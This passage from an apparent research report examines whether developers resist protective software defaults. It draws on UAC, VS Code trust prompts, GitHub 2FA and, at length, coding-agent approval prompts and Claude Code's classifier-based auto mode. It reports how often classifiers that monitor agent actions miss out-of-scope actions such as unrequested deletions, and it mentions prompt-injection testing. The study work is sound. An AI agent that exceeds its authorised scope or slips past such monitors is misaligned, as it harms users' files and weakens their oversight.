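Reactance could also matter even if it is rare. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, 50 of every 1,000 developers wanted approval prompts but turned them off in irritation. A team would need about 1,500 users on each version of its agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. Most of the disclosure experiments were far smaller.

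## Whether developers resist protective software settings more than other people

No published study appears to compare reactance to the same default in developers and other people, so the idea that developers are especially likely to resist is untested. Figures from earlier software show that people can complain loudly about a safeguard while most of them keep it. When developers explain why they skim or skip an agent's approval prompts, they mostly mention speed, repetition and trust.

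### Four claims about developer culture

People who expect a revolt against approval prompts often blame "developer culture", a term too vague to test because it could mean at least four things.

| Claim | What it predicts if developers and others get the same default | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expect full control of their machines | Developers feel a greater threat to their freedom, even before a prompt has cost them time | Reactance |
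| Developers think they can judge the risk themselves | Developers opt out more when they believe the risk is low, and new facts can change their minds | Mostly preference, but reactance if they also feel talked down to |
| Peers admire working without safeguards | Developers opt out more when colleagues can see their settings | Signaling |
| Developers have the skill to remove a safeguard | Of the people who want to opt out, more developers manage it | Ease of opting out |

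Only the first claim is directly about reactance. The fourth is about how easily people can act on any reason for opting out. A mildly annoyed developer may opt out while a furious beginner stays protected, because only the developer knows how to change the setting. A vendor that sees more opt-outs among developers therefore can't conclude that they are more prone to reactance.

People other than developers also expect to control their computers. *User Account Control*, a 2008 article by Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, reports that 75% of Windows machines had a single account with full administrative privileges, excluding machines in businesses and in homes with parental controls. Fathi attributes this partly to how Windows set up the first account and partly to people wanting and expecting to be in control. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* cites the same 75% when it refers to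 "admin (aka developer) customers", but most of those machines can't have belonged to developers.

Some evidence suggests that developers are overconfident about risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners, in which 73% said they fully understood how their AI agents behaved, yet 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions with 14 participants, most of whom said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that nobody had pointed out. This gap between concern and behavior appeared at every level of experience. It is a reason to doubt developers' judgment of risk, but it doesn't show that they resent safeguards.

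Researchers know very little about what developers' peers admire. *The Social Psychology of Software Security (Psycurity)* (2024) found only one study of individual psychology in secure software development and one of social psychology. It also cites a 2019 review of workplace security rules in general, which concluded that compliance depends much more on attitudes, personal norms and beliefs about what others expect than on how hard it is to comply or how severe the threat is. If that is true of developers, their colleagues' opinions could matter a lot. But those opinions could favor safeguards, since a team may think less of someone whose agent deleted a database.

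*SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024) reviews 148 papers on safe and secure defaults. One found that developers had introduced vulnerabilities by disabling security measures, and another warned that developers build faulty workarounds when a simplified design removes their choices. But the review also cites evidence that developers tend to use whatever security features their provider turns on by default. Ruohonen concludes that most claims about human behavior in this literature lack robust evidence.

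### Windows Vista's permission prompts

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, is probably the most notorious approval prompt shown to the public. By default, Windows asked for permission before any change that affected the whole system, such as installing a program. In the first months after Vista's release, people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, measured from logging on to logging off or 24 hours at most.

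People complained a lot about User Account Control (UAC) in Windows. One user objected that Windows kept asking whether they wanted "to do what I just told the computer to do". In March 2008 the editor of the magazine *Maximum PC* called UAC the worst feature ever and wrote that "most users turn it off after mere moments".

In *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008), Microsoft checked the editor's claim against 9 million sessions from the last three months of 2007. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84% earlier. So the complaints were very misleading about how many people had turned it off.

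The other 12% is only a rough guide to the opt-out rate. It counts sessions rather than people. It also includes sessions from people who had not opted out, because retailers were selling computers with UAC already off, a practice that Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* calls shameful. But Fathi admits that the setting was hard to find, so some people who wanted to turn UAC off may have failed or given up.

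These figures also contain almost no information about developers. Fathi reports only that "some power users" had disabled UAC. If developers accounted for 5% of the sessions, they could all have turned it off without pushing the total above 12%.

UAC was more widely used than the complaints suggested, but many people who kept it probably got little protection from it. Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. Most of the requests may have been harmless, but in one laboratory study only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared. Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The 88% figure therefore made UAC look more protective than it was.

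DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes how Microsoft compared two versions of the default while developing Windows 7. Half of a group of ordinary users got a prompt for every system change, as in Vista, and the other half got one only when a program tried to make a change. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions with the full set of prompts and 4% with the reduced set. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection. If the prompts had mainly threatened people's freedom, the first one should have been enough to annoy them. The threshold of two suggests that the interruptions bothered people more than any threat to their freedom.

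Microsoft made the reduced set the default in its test release and got complaints that it was too weak. Many people who commented on DeVaan's article wanted an extra prompt whenever anything tried to change the UAC setting itself. According to DeVaan, much of the feedback came from people who planned to use the strictest setting but worried about everyone else. People who comment on an engineering blog aren't typical of technical users, but their comments show that some technical users want more prompts.

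### Visual Studio Code's trust question

Microsoft later added a safeguard to Visual Studio Code, its code editor for developers. Opening someone else's project in the editor can run malicious code hidden in the project. In 2021 the editor began asking people whether they trusted whoever wrote the files in each folder they opened. If they said no, it opened the folder in Restricted Mode, which disables features that could run code.

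Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, acknowledges complaints on Twitter, Reddit and the project's issue tracker about a large dialog that kept appearing for new folders. Microsoft has not published the share of users who turned it off, so the complaints can't be compared with an opt-out rate. But Dias also describes how people behaved with an earlier design, and their behavior did not resemble widespread resistance.

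That earlier design was a purer protective default. Every folder opened in Restricted Mode, and a small notification let people grant trust. Very few did. In user studies, people overlooked the notification, thought they had broken something, and spent their time trying to fix it. They stayed protected because they didn't know about the setting, and they blamed themselves instead of Microsoft. In the usage data alone, the low opt-out rate would have looked like a success.

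The team therefore switched to asking people whether they trust a folder as soon as they open it, which is closer to active choice than to a default. To ask less often, it let people trust a parent folder and everything inside it at once.

Dias had turned off the trust dialog on one of his machines, so any folder he hadn't already marked as trusted opened directly in Restricted Mode. A count of people who disabled the dialog would include him as an opt-out, although he had kept the protection and removed only the interruption. A coding-agent team could make the same mistake if it treated everyone who turned off prompts as unprotected, even those who had limited the agent to a few harmless actions instead.

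Microsoft has kept the feature despite the complaints. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) quotes a team member who points out that people who trust a malicious folder would be vulnerable even with stricter defaults elsewhere. The prompt asking whether to trust a folder can't protect people who click yes without thinking.

### Browser warnings on Linux

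For browser warnings, unlike Workspace Trust, there is a figure for how often technical users override a protective default. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* studied more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. When a browser suspects a page is dangerous, it blocks the page by default, but the user can often continue anyway.

Symantec's *Don't Ignore Warnings* summarizes a study in which people continued past 20.4% of phishing warnings on average, while Linux users continued past 32.9%. Linux users are probably more technical than most people, so this is some evidence that technical people override safeguards more often.

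It isn't evidence of greater reactance, though. Linux users may be better at recognizing false alarms, may wrongly believe that they are, or may visit different sites. Many Linux users also aren't developers, and many developers use Windows or a Mac.

The choice of browser seemed to matter at least as much as technical skill. Chrome users continued past warnings about a site's encrypted connection 73.4% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Firefox users. This twofold gap is larger than the one between Linux users and the average, although it involves a different type of warning and the two browsers may attract different people. If developers dismiss a team's prompts, it makes sense to check the prompts before blaming the developers.

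### GitHub's compulsory second login step

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, went beyond a default and made two-factor authentication (2FA) mandatory for everyone who contributes code. 2FA requires proof of identity in addition to a password. GitHub announced the requirement in May 2022. It took effect in stages from March 2023, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023).

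Nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had turned on 2FA by the following April, according to GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024). The number of active contributors using 2FA rose by 54%. GitHub has not published a count of complaints, but support requests about 2FA fell by a third, which it credits to research and design work before the launch. Support requests are a poor measure of resentment, because people usually make them when they can't log in rather than to object to a policy.

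The 95% enrollment rate shows that developers will accept a safeguard to keep using a service they need. It doesn't show how many would have kept 2FA if it had been a default they could decline. The remaining 5% weren't necessarily refusing, since GitHub reports that people were still enrolling.

Reactance theory offers one reason a mandate might meet less resistance than a default. In the experiments by Laurin and others described earlier, people rationalized a restriction that was certain to take effect. GitHub gave contributors ten months' notice of a rule it clearly meant to enforce. But a developer who dislikes a default knows they can change it.

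GitHub's rule is a weak test of whether developers resent losing control of their own machines. It covers an account on GitHub's servers, and a login step interrupts people far less often than an agent that asks for approval before every command.

### Reactance to security rules at work

Researchers have studied reactance to workplace security rules, but mostly among employees in general. Lowry and Moody (2015), in *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model (CRCM) to explain opposing motivations to comply*, examined how 320 professionals in various industries would respond to a typical memo announcing a new security policy. In their model, an organization's controls push employees to comply, while reactance pushes them to ignore the policy, work around it or do the opposite.

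The results supported most of the model, in that the relationships generally ran in the predicted directions. This doesn't mean that they were strong or that many employees would break the rules. People's reactions to a memo may also differ from their behavior after months under the policy.

In a second test, Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015) studied 553 professionals to learn why employees might retaliate against stricter security rules by misusing company computers (*Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*). Their model combined reactance with employees' sense of unfair treatment, and the results again supported most of it. Trust in the organization could reduce retaliation.

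Studies of security rules use the word "reactance" in different senses. In one widely tested model of compliance, it means denying that a security problem exists. Gerdin (2024), in *Validating and extending the unified model of information security policy compliance*, tested this model with 90 employees of a Swedish government organization. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether fear makes this denial more or less likely. People can deny a problem without feeling that they have lost any freedom, so none of these results is evidence about reactance as Brehm defined it.

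Formal rules seem to help more than they hurt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls on Employee Information Security*, that formal controls indirectly increase compliance by changing how employees perceive informal ones. This finding does not show whether developers resist more than other employees.

### Why developers keep or skip approval prompts

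Two studies from 2026 asked developers about approval prompts directly. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Respondents could agree with more than one statement.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| I skim them | 34% |
| I approve them by default | 21% |
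| I refuse blanket permission and prefer to answer each time | 22% |
| I have become less careful over time | 34% |
| I would never grant full administrative access | 56% |
| I want finer control over permissions or resources | 56% |

Interviewees who skimmed or skipped the prompts gave mainly practical reasons. One said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Others were tired, had a deadline, or had seen the same request many times. Some paid less attention because the agent ran in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. These reasons match three of the causes listed earlier: preference, lost time and worn-out attention.

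None of the reasons Salerno and colleagues report is about feeling controlled or patronized. This is only weak evidence against reactance, because they did not ask whether people felt the prompts threatened their freedom. People may also find it easier to say that a prompt is slow than that it makes them feel bossed around. Since the survey's answer options came from the interviews, a motive that none of the 18 interviewees mentioned was unlikely to show up in the survey.

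Many developers keep safeguards. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. Some may have left a default in place, but 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which suggests they saw a use for some prompts.

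People may keep prompts because they want control of their machines. One interviewee did not want the agent to update anything in their local environment, and others ruled out access to passwords or personal files. The first claim about developer culture may therefore be true but still lead to the wrong prediction about behavior.

Developers who keep the prompts don't always read them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside tools (36%). Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely as everyone else to approve actions without close review.

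Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Overconfidence could explain this, but some developers may instead have relied on watching the agent's output rather than on the approval prompts. More than half of the respondents watched the output and stepped in when necessary.

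The same survey casts doubt on whether developers share a single culture. Wu and colleagues asked people how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. Even in testing, where agents got the most freedom, 12% of developers supervised them closely, and 13% let them work independently in planning, where agents got the least. A default based on the typical developer would suit many developers badly.

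When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 developers who answered mentioned more reliable work. But 59% asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of its actions, or a way to undo them. One respondent wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without having to supervise every action. Someone like this might turn off approval prompts but gladly accept a stricter limit that never interrupts them. If a team mistook the opt-out for hostility to safeguards, it would offer them less protection than they wanted.

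### The missing comparison

Testing whether developers are more reactant would require giving developers and other people the same default and measuring how much each group perceives it as a threat to their freedom. The two groups would need similar experience with the software and an equally easy way to opt out.

A study comparing developers with other people would need many participants. If the two groups are the same size, detecting that a default bothers developers more than others takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size across both groups. A survey of a few dozen developers would be too small to settle the question.

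## What usage data show about approval prompts in coding agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, most paid testers approved a dangerous command among their routine prompts. These results suggest that prompts often protect people poorly. The results fit habituation and lost time better than reactance, but the usage figures don't measure anger or perceived threat to freedom.

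### What the Claude Code figures count

Most of the figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company stopped using prompts as the default. Several concern shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs or change files. Each figure is a share of a different total.

| Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 97% approved | Individual approval prompts |
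| 39% rejected | Plans that the agent presented for approval |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |
| 62% had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | Users |
| 49.5% had written a rule allowing some shell commands | Active users of the command-line version in June 2026 |

The 97% approval rate is a share of prompts, so someone who answers 200 prompts counts 200 times, while someone who always works in bypass mode hardly counts. The rate therefore leaves out many of the people who disliked the prompts most.

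If 25% of sessions run in bypass mode, the share of developers who use it may be different. Suppose one developer starts ten sessions a day in bypass mode, and ten others each start three a day with prompts. Bypass mode then accounts for 10 of 40 sessions (25%) but only one of 11 developers (9%).

The 62% figure counts developers who once clicked "don't ask again" for a command that runs tests together with those who never see a prompt. It also includes people who tried bypass mode and went back to prompts, so it doesn't measure how many currently work without them.

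The 49.5% covers both narrow and very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave up most of the protection, while if they are shares of rule writers, about half did. Some of them may have done so unintentionally because they didn't realize how much their rule allowed.

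### Why careful reviewers could also approve 97%

Suppose one prompt in a hundred involves a dangerous command. The approval rate would then barely differ between a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones (99%) and one who approves every prompt without reading any (100%).

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reviews actions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustration based on use inside OpenAI, the classifier approved 713 of the 720 actions it reviewed (99%), a slightly higher share than the 97% of requests that users approved. The two companies' agents ask about different things, but the comparison suggests that users may approve so many requests mainly because most are harmless.

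Anthropic agrees that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It still takes the approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, and points out that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts. Habituation would produce this difference if users see plans much less often than prompts. But a plan gives users more to disagree with, and rejecting one can be an ordinary step in improving it. A desire to avoid losing time would also produce the difference, because a bad plan can waste an hour of work. It is unclear whether reactance would, since refusing a command doesn't restore the freedom to work without interruptions.

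*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, reports a lower approval rate of 93%. Rejections therefore fell from 7% of prompts in that report to 3% in the later one. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

### Reasons for turning prompts off

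The time it takes to answer prompts could explain many opt-outs. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) timed 34 people answering 18 prompts from a simulated agent. They took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per prompt. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. At eight seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes a day, and the agent may sit idle for much longer if the developer is doing something else.

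OpenAI has seen similar behavior. Trębacz and colleagues write that approval requirements frustrate users, who then switch to a mode without enforced limits or write rules that allow far too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" allowed every command that starts with "python". They attribute the frustration to restrictions that make long background sessions impossible. They do not report how frustrated users were or whether users felt controlled, so the frustration may not be reactance.

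*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. The researchers write that these users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user might have approved the damage. The reports can't show how risky letting agents act without asking is, because they leave out users whose files weren't damaged.

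Small surveys suggest that some people choose permanent approval just to dismiss a prompt. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 AI agent users said they did this, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Such a choice is weak evidence that they would want the agent to run the same command next month. Salerno and colleagues also warn vendors against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

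If the main problem with prompts is the time they take, developers should welcome protections that interrupt them less. One such protection is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can reach. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't measure whether fewer of these developers went on to use bypass mode.

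### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To test whether people notice danger in approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and counted how many refused a dangerous prompt. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

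Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers caught a command that the classifier missed, and vice versa. The rest of this table is calculated from those figures.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
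| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of habituation in Anthropic's data, though testers may also have been tired or in a hurry to finish. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts could also differ from the others.

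Even early in a session, though, about 83% of testers approved the command, so repetition during the session can't explain most of those approvals. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, and others may not have understood the command. Some may also have reasoned, like some of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed, that little could go wrong in a test environment.

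In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. If the respondents are right, developers working on their own projects might catch more than the paid testers did. But people often overestimate how carefully they read, so the survey isn't enough to establish this.

The comparison also favors the classifier in some ways. Software that compares each action with the user's request should easily catch a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the task. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked safe actions in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company makes both the agent and the classifier, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. I think the experiment is good evidence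 that routine prompts often fail, but weaker evidence that the 13.6% and 89% figures apply to real work.

### Other tests of people and classifiers

People caught much more in Yan's study, where the 34 participants who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond the task they had given the agent. None of these participants worked in the software industry. They answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven of those were for actions that went beyond the task. They also had nothing to do except supervise the agent.

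Some of their approvals were reasonable. Most of these participants (88%) let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would appreciate, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were traveling. So people can be selective when prompts are few and easy to understand.

In another group, a model approved some routine actions and referred the rest to participants. It referred all seven actions that went too far, and participants approved them 46% of the time. A classifier that refers risky actions to a person therefore still depends on that person's judgment.

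A third group of 35 people set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Their options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%). They probably wouldn't have chosen it so often if being asked felt like a threat to their freedom. Participants in all three groups also felt highly in control. But they spent about 11 minutes on the study and hadn't faced hundreds of prompts a day, so developers might choose differently.

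Classifiers do worse when the danger is less obvious. In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The company called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

An independent test found many more errors. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three agents tasks such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, often without saying exactly which jobs or files the agents could touch.

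| Agent | Out-of-scope actions the classifier allowed | Authorized actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. When the researchers added the missing rules, Claude Code's classifier allowed 8% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% of the authorized ones.

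These results are compatible with the 89%, because going beyond an unstated limit is different from running an obviously dangerous command. They also show what a prompt could add, since the user may know whose files they are. But Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same actions, so we don't know whether users would have noticed. The Claude Code figures are also imprecise, because the classifier allowed 10 of the same 24 actions in one run and 16 in another.

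Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with classifier review. Some of the difference may come from riskier work in the manual sessions, since users chose which type of review to use and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

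### What changes with experience

Developers rely less on approval prompts as they use Claude Code more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The increase was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign of growing trust. Anthropic adds that prompts were the default, so some people may have been adjusting the agent to suit their preferences. The increase could also reflect which users remained in the data. The analysis covered people who had joined after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, someone had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more inclined to work without prompts from the beginning, and they also had the most time to save by skipping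 them.

Reactance predicts that some people will opt out right away, but the 20% figure for newer users doesn't show whether they did. Fifty sessions is long enough to see hundreds of prompts, and the figure doesn't separate people who opted out before the first prompt from those who opted out after hundreds. Some people may also have opted out early because they were working in a sandbox or had already used another agent.

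Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* gives the increase less weight, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

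Some increase in interruptions is almost inevitable, because a developer who no longer approves each action has to interrupt the agent to correct one. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). So most interruptions may have had little to do with safety, but people who keep correcting an agent are still paying attention to it.

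The table compares the main findings with what each explanation predicts.

| Finding | Habituation | Lost time | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users approve 97% of prompts | Fits | Fits, because approving is quick | No clear prediction |
| Users reject 39% of plans but 3% of prompts | Fits if plans are rarer | Fits, because a bad plan wastes more time | No clear prediction |
| Testers catch fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts | Fits | Fits if they start to hurry | Fits only if growing irritation makes them careless |
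| Half of command-line users write a rule that allows some commands | Fits poorly, because people can approve without reading | Fits | Fits partly, though other prompts remain |
| 62% of users have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | Fits poorly, for the same reason | Fits | Fits |
| A quarter of sessions start in bypass mode | Fits poorly, for the same reason | Fits | Fits |
| Working without approvals becomes twice as common with experience | Fits poorly, for the same reason | Fits | Fits only if irritation builds up |

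Lost time could explain every row, but it may not be the only cause. A developer may save time and also enjoy being free of the prompts. Growing trust in the agent and a preference for less supervision would also explain several rows.

### The move from prompts to classifier review

Anthropic calls its version of classifier review "auto mode". It introduced the feature as a preview on March 24 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and opened it to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Enterprise customers and people using the agent through cloud services still had to opt in.

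On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the Visual Studio Code editor, if the user has a recent version.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Most riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to the classifier, a second AI model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first check errs toward blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the second check reduced false blocks from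 8.5% to 0.4%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. At OpenAI, a similar system in Codex cut interruptions by a factor of about 200. In the company's illustration, the agent stopped three times with classifier review, instead of 720 times for manual approval.

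The change shows that Anthropic no longer thinks routine prompts protect most users well enough to justify the interruptions. Users' response to classifier review can help explain why they disliked the prompts, because the new default interrupts them less but also gives them less say over individual actions. They should like it if they mainly objected to losing time, but they might resent the classifier too if they mainly objected to software interfering with their decisions.

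The limited evidence suggests that people avoid approval prompts because of the time they take, more than because of reactance. By April, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI came from sessions with classifier review, even though employees could use other modes. This share may overstate how many employees had switched, because classifier review makes very long sessions possible. Employees may also be keener on their own company's product than outsiders are.

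In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro "hated babysitting approval prompts". Before auto mode existed, one of them had started building a substitute that approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Building a new way to control the agent suggests that this engineer did not object to all control over it.

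### Objections to the new default

Reactance theory gives some reason to expect complaints about auto mode. The mode temporarily suspends the broadest rules users have written to allow commands, which takes away a freedom they had deliberately claimed. It also blocks sending code or passwords to outside destinations, however clearly the user asks, whereas a prompt leaves that decision to the user. But people can leave auto mode with one keyboard shortcut, which should keep any reactance weak.

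Some public commenters worry that the default is too loose. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

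Vonk had already chosen auto mode for his own work in June. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), he considers the new default a different matter because it also applies to people who have never thought about the setting. Both writers worry that other people will have too little protection, rather than objecting to being controlled themselves, much like the Windows users who wanted a stricter default for everyone else.

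The 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* were also cautious. Fourteen said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks, and one would not use it at all. When the researchers described a case in which auto mode would approve an action but their own tool would ask first, all 16 trusted the tool that asked, perhaps partly out of politeness toward the researchers.

Some developers who like auto mode still want to approve certain actions themselves. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, goes back to checking each step when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health set the classifier to block messages to other people on his behalf. Both chose more protection than the default gave them, though Anthropic selected these customers for an article promoting the feature.

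Complaints about blocked actions are harder to find. At Gusto, about 10% of session records since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a false-block rate of 0.4% would by itself produce at least one block in about 10% of 25-action sessions (1 − 0.996^25). One Gusto engineer said the blocks he saw made sense, but a team would need to check a sample of them to estimate how many were mistakes.

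Claude Code's classifier blocked 37% of the authorized actions in Yang and colleagues' tests, so people doing similar work could have more reason to complain. A developer has better grounds for feeling overruled when the software blocks a clear request than when it only requires a click on "approve".

Some users also object to safeguards because of cost. In a forum post titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a Codex customer noticed that classifier review accounted for far more of their company's activity than the models it had chosen, and asked whether review could be turned off. Opting out for this reason would look like rejecting a safeguard in usage data, even though the customer's concern was consumption. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for its classifier's extra processing a week before it changed the default.

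Anthropic does not appear to have published the most useful figure, the share of users who went back to manual approval or bypass mode after August 14. Users who had never chosen a default were moved to auto mode automatically, while some who had chosen one were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Comparing the two groups would show how many people accepted auto mode as a default and how many picked it when asked. The groups also differ in that the second had already cared enough to change a setting, so a randomized trial would be needed to confirm the comparison.

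## How to design and test a protective default

The evidence best supports a protective default that rarely interrupts people, explains who should change it, and lets them relax it a little without switching it off. No published trial appears to have tested this combination in a coding agent, so a team should run one before assuming it works.

### Whether to set a default or ask

A default suits a setting where most people need the same thing and many can't yet judge the options, while active choice suits people who have differing needs and understand their own situation. Desiraju and Dietvorst (2023), in *Reason Defaults*, compared the two in five preregistered studies with 4,210 people. They also tested a "reason default", which preselects the option that is best for most people and explains why it is preselected and who should choose something else.

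In two of the studies, people put a $1 payment into a simulated savings account for 20 years. They chose between a Roth plan, which taxes the money at the start, and a traditional plan, which taxes it at the end. Everyone in one study read that their tax rate would probably rise, which made the Roth plan better, while everyone in the other read that it would probably fall. The Roth plan was the default in both studies whenever there was one.

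| Share who chose the better plan | No default or explanation | Explanation only | Default only | Default with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default was right for them | 87% | about 89% | 94% | 92% |
| Default was wrong for them | about 40% | about 70% | 36% | 56% |

The approximate figures are calculated from averages in Desiraju (2023), in *Essays on Information in Consumer Contexts*, assuming groups of equal size.

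The best arrangement depends on how many people the default is wrong for. If that share is *s*, adding an explanation to the default costs 2 points among everyone else and gains 20 points among them. The two balance when

0.02 × (1 − *s*) = 0.20 × *s*

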